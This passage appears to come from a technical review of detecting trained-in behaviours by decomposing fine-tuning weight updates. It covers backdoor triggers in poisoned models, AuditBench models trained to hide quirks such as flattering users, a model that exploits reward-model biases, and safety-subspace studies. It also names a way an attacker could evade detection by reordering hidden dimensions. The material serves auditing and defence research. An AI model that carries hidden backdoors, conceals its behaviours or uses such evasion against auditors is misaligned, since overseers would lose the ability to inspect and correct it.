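| RL on poisoned preferences | one phrase | 99.8% | 0.7% |

They attribute the 67% detection rate to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with three rare words, detection rose only to 70%, so the common words are unlikely to be the main reason.

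The directions seem to detect the trigger more than the harmful behaviour. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoor began to work after about 250 training steps, but the method already caught every case at step 100 when the trigger was one phrase or two phrases together. At least half of these models' training prompts contained a trigger, a proportion that a real attacker might not risk.

The trigger direction isn't necessarily the strongest. In one of the RL models, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was the 12th strongest in its matrix. An auditor who examined just the top few could have missed it.

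Trigger phrases are unusual text, so other directions might detect them too. Zhong and Raghunathan partly tested this by decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, this caught every trigger in two of the five RL models but only 7% in another. The subtraction evidently helps, and a test with random directions would show how much of the remaining success depends on the update.

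Changing a model's hidden states along a direction tests whether that direction affects behaviour. One model had gone through "unlearning", or training to remove knowledge, which cut its score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from its hidden states, the score rose to 56.2%, though only with looser settings that raised the false-alarm rate to 8.5%. Another model had been trained on false facts about Harry Potter to make it forget the real ones. The method detected 91% of questions on the topic, but removing the directions didn't bring back correct answers. A direction can therefore show that a topic was in the training data without controlling what the model learned about it.

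### Directions in released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to find out what developers had trained into them. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarities and had GPT-5.1 describe ten from each end in at most ten words. They then counted keywords in the descriptions.

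OLMo's training data is public, so they could also check samples of 3,000 examples from its SFT and DPO data:

| Topic | Share of SFT data | Share of DPO data | Directions (of about 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.6% | 7.3% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.1% | 0.5% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.8% | 15 |
| Midjourney prompts | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0 |

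Midjourney is an image generator, and writing prompts for it is an unusual task in a chat model's training. The result looks genuine, because the word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of the conversations that were most extreme for OLMo, compared with at most 0.2% for three unlearned models. The match with the training data is less precise than it looks, since 0.13% of the SFT sample is only four examples.

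The evidence for marketing is much weaker. OLMo's data contains a lot of marketing text, but only two of its directions relate to marketing, compared with five each in Qwen and Llama. The word "marketing" was also about as common in the extreme conversations of the unlearned models (1.4–1.8%) as in OLMo's (1.6%). The comparison is rough because the unlearned models processed fewer conversations, but it suggests marketing text tends to be extreme regardless of a model's training.

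Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training data can be present without changing a model's behaviour much. For example, OLMo scored only 8.5% on GSM8K despite all its mathematics data. They recommend checking what a model does, and such checks support some of their findings. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, far more than the other models, and used emojis in 50% of answers to suitable prompts. But small differences in the number of directions mean little, since OLMo had one and Llama had two, yet OLMo used emojis in 26% of answers and Llama in 6%.

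Many directions also seem to have mixed functions. The two most extreme conversations for one Llama direction were Chinese political texts, but the other eight covered programming, Japanese and the First World War. Someone who read only the top two would have called the direction political.

The method can only reveal behaviours that occur in the sampled conversations, so it misses a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also warn that an attacker could evade it by reordering the model's hidden dimensions, which makes subtracting the base model's weights meaningless.

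### Why a singular vector need not match a behaviour

Singular vectors are perpendicular by construction, but nothing forces the behaviours a model learns to use perpendicular directions. Suppose training adds two behaviours, each a channel of strength 1. They read perpendicular inputs v_a and v_b, but their output directions a and b are 60° apart:

ΔW = a v_aᵀ + b v_bᵀ

The SVD of this update has singular values of 1.22 and 0.71. The stronger output direction is proportional to a + b, an average of the two behaviours, and the weaker is proportional to a − b, the contrast between them. Neither direction matches a single behaviour, even though the stronger one holds 75% of the energy. If a and b were perpendicular, the two singular values would be equal, and any rotation within the pair would give an equally valid decomposition.

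Monitoring could still work in this example. A hidden state in the direction of a has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the first direction and 0.5 with the second, so monitoring either direction might detect it. A high detection rate therefore shows that the monitored directions together capture a behaviour, but not that each direction represents one.

An update's strongest directions are easier to interpret when the model is trained on a fixed trigger phrase. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if training repeatedly changes a matrix's output for one fixed input, the steps add up to a single direction that responds to that input. Chat training uses far more varied inputs, which may be why its directions are harder to interpret.

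### Exposing a hidden behaviour with one channel

An experiment on AuditBench tested whether the strongest channel can expose a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. AuditBench contains 56 LoRA-trained models. Each has one of 14 hidden quirks, such as flattering certain users, and was further trained not to admit it. The auditors kept only the strongest channel of each update and asked the model 15 questions about its habits. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses about the quirk, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

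The success rate was 85–98% for models that learned their quirk from documents describing it, but only 18–38% for those that learned it from example conversations. The method did worst on quirks that appear only in particular contexts.

The auditors suggest that the strongest direction holds the quirk and the weaker ones hold the training to conceal it, but they have not verified this. Truncation might instead just weaken the concealment. Before the concealment training, the models taught from documents admitted their quirk 59% of the time and the others 10.5%, which could explain much of the gap. Scaling the whole update down to the size of the truncated one would test whether it matters which directions are kept.

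They also tried a model trained to exploit 52 known biases in a reward model. They found none of the biases using one channel, and three of the 52 using two or three channels. This fits the idea that several behaviours spread over several channels, but the result comes from only one model.

### Frequent words

A strong direction may also reflect token frequency. As described earlier, Altaf found that the strongest output directions in late layers tend to favour frequent tokens. Altaf passed the top direction of each down-matrix update through the model's output head and correlated the resulting token scores with how often each token occurred in the training text. This method skips any layers in between, so it gives only a rough estimate of the direction's effect.

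As a baseline, 5% of random directions exceed a correlation of about 0.19. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top direction exceeded this level in most of the last nine layers after training on instructions or code, but only in the last layer after training on Wikipedia. Altaf treats this as a loose pattern because the test covers 24 layers and four training runs without correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, it is a good reason to check whether a late-layer direction reflects token frequency before interpreting it as something else.

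### Telling training objectives apart

Even if single directions are hard to interpret, many together might identify a model's training method. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 LoRA updates to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Ten came from SFT on answers people preferred. Most of the others came from DPO with the preferences reversed, which taught the model to be either more harmful or less helpful. Paul then trained a simple classifier on the updates' norms, their spectral shapes and the similarity of their singular vectors to those of an average SFT update.

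The classifier separated every pair of groups perfectly, and it weighted the similarity of the singular vectors about ten times as heavily as spectral shape. This agrees with Altaf's finding that training data affects the directions more than the spectrum.

The classifier may have achieved its perfect scores by recognising the training method, since the normal updates used SFT and the harmful ones used DPO. Comparing the two DPO groups avoids this problem, but that test set had only five updates. If three came from one group and two from the other, random scores would separate the groups perfectly one time in ten.

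The DPO updates within each group also appear to share the same 200 training examples and random seed and to differ mainly in the number of steps. A classifier could therefore recognise the examples without detecting the objective. This is a serious concern because when Altaf swapped half the preference labels on the same text, the leading directions barely changed. Training with each objective on several different data samples would be a much better test.

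Paul also reports that the updates' output directions are nearly perpendicular to the directions in the hidden state that distinguish the two objectives, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.098. This comparison isn't informative, because Paul trained only query and value matrices, which don't write into the hidden state. The updates' input directions would be the right ones to compare.

### Does safety training have its own subspace?

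Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoX* that safety training uses its own directions. If so, developers could protect those directions while a customer fine-tunes the model for something else. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and found that the six strongest directions of each matrix's update were enough to restore the trained model's safety. They then added 1.25 times that part of the update to the trained model and fine-tuned it on other data. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

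| Later fine-tuning | Ordinary model | Six directions amplified |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The model still learned mathematics almost as well, scoring 36.5% compared with 37.1%. But the method isn't reliable everywhere. In a version of Llama with about a third as much safety training, it raised the success rate of one attack from 69% to 81%. It also barely helped Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

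These results show that a few directions can be enough for safety, but not that those directions are specific to it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether they are, using five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned each chat model further, then kept only the part of the new update that lay along the strongest directions of the original alignment update. If those directions were specific to safety, they should affect harmful learning more than useful learning.

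In the test below, the new training data was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the new update kept (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | GSM8K | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Along a random half of directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| Along the strongest half | 55% | 1.80 |
| Along the strongest 99% | 58% | 1.92 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

The strongest directions had a larger effect than random ones on both mathematics and harmfulness. They held no more of the new update's energy than random directions, so a change along them seems to affect behaviour more than an equal change along random ones. The individual scores should be treated with caution, because dropping 1% of the directions lowered harmfulness by 0.24, twice the difference between the strongest and random halves.

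Removing the strongest directions from the new update didn't selectively reduce harm either. When Ponkshe and colleagues did this, mathematics scores fell faster than when they removed random directions, but harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases.

They also compared the subspaces of the updates directly. Useful and harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with each other than either did with alignment training. This could be because both started from the same chat model, since Altaf found that runs from one model share directions whatever the data. A shared starting model does not as easily explain why, in models trained specifically for safety, the safety update overlapped more with later mathematics training than with later harmful training.

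The two papers are compatible. The strongest directions of an alignment update may be powerful ones that many kinds of training can use, and amplifying them may strengthen safety because that update taught safety. Ponkshe and colleagues take their results as evidence against any separate linear subspace for safety. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they tested subspaces from the SVD of whole updates, and a method that uses labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour might find a more specific subspace. *LSSF* (2026) takes roughly this approach, looking for a low-rank safety subspace in the model's activations on chosen examples.

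The strongest directions may also depend on the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produces directions almost perpendicular to the pretrained model's main directions, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But these safety directions could still overlap with those that mathematics or coding would use. A more direct test for a separate safety subspace would be to train separate LoRA updates for safety and for mathematics from the same model, then compare their directions with those from repeated safety runs.
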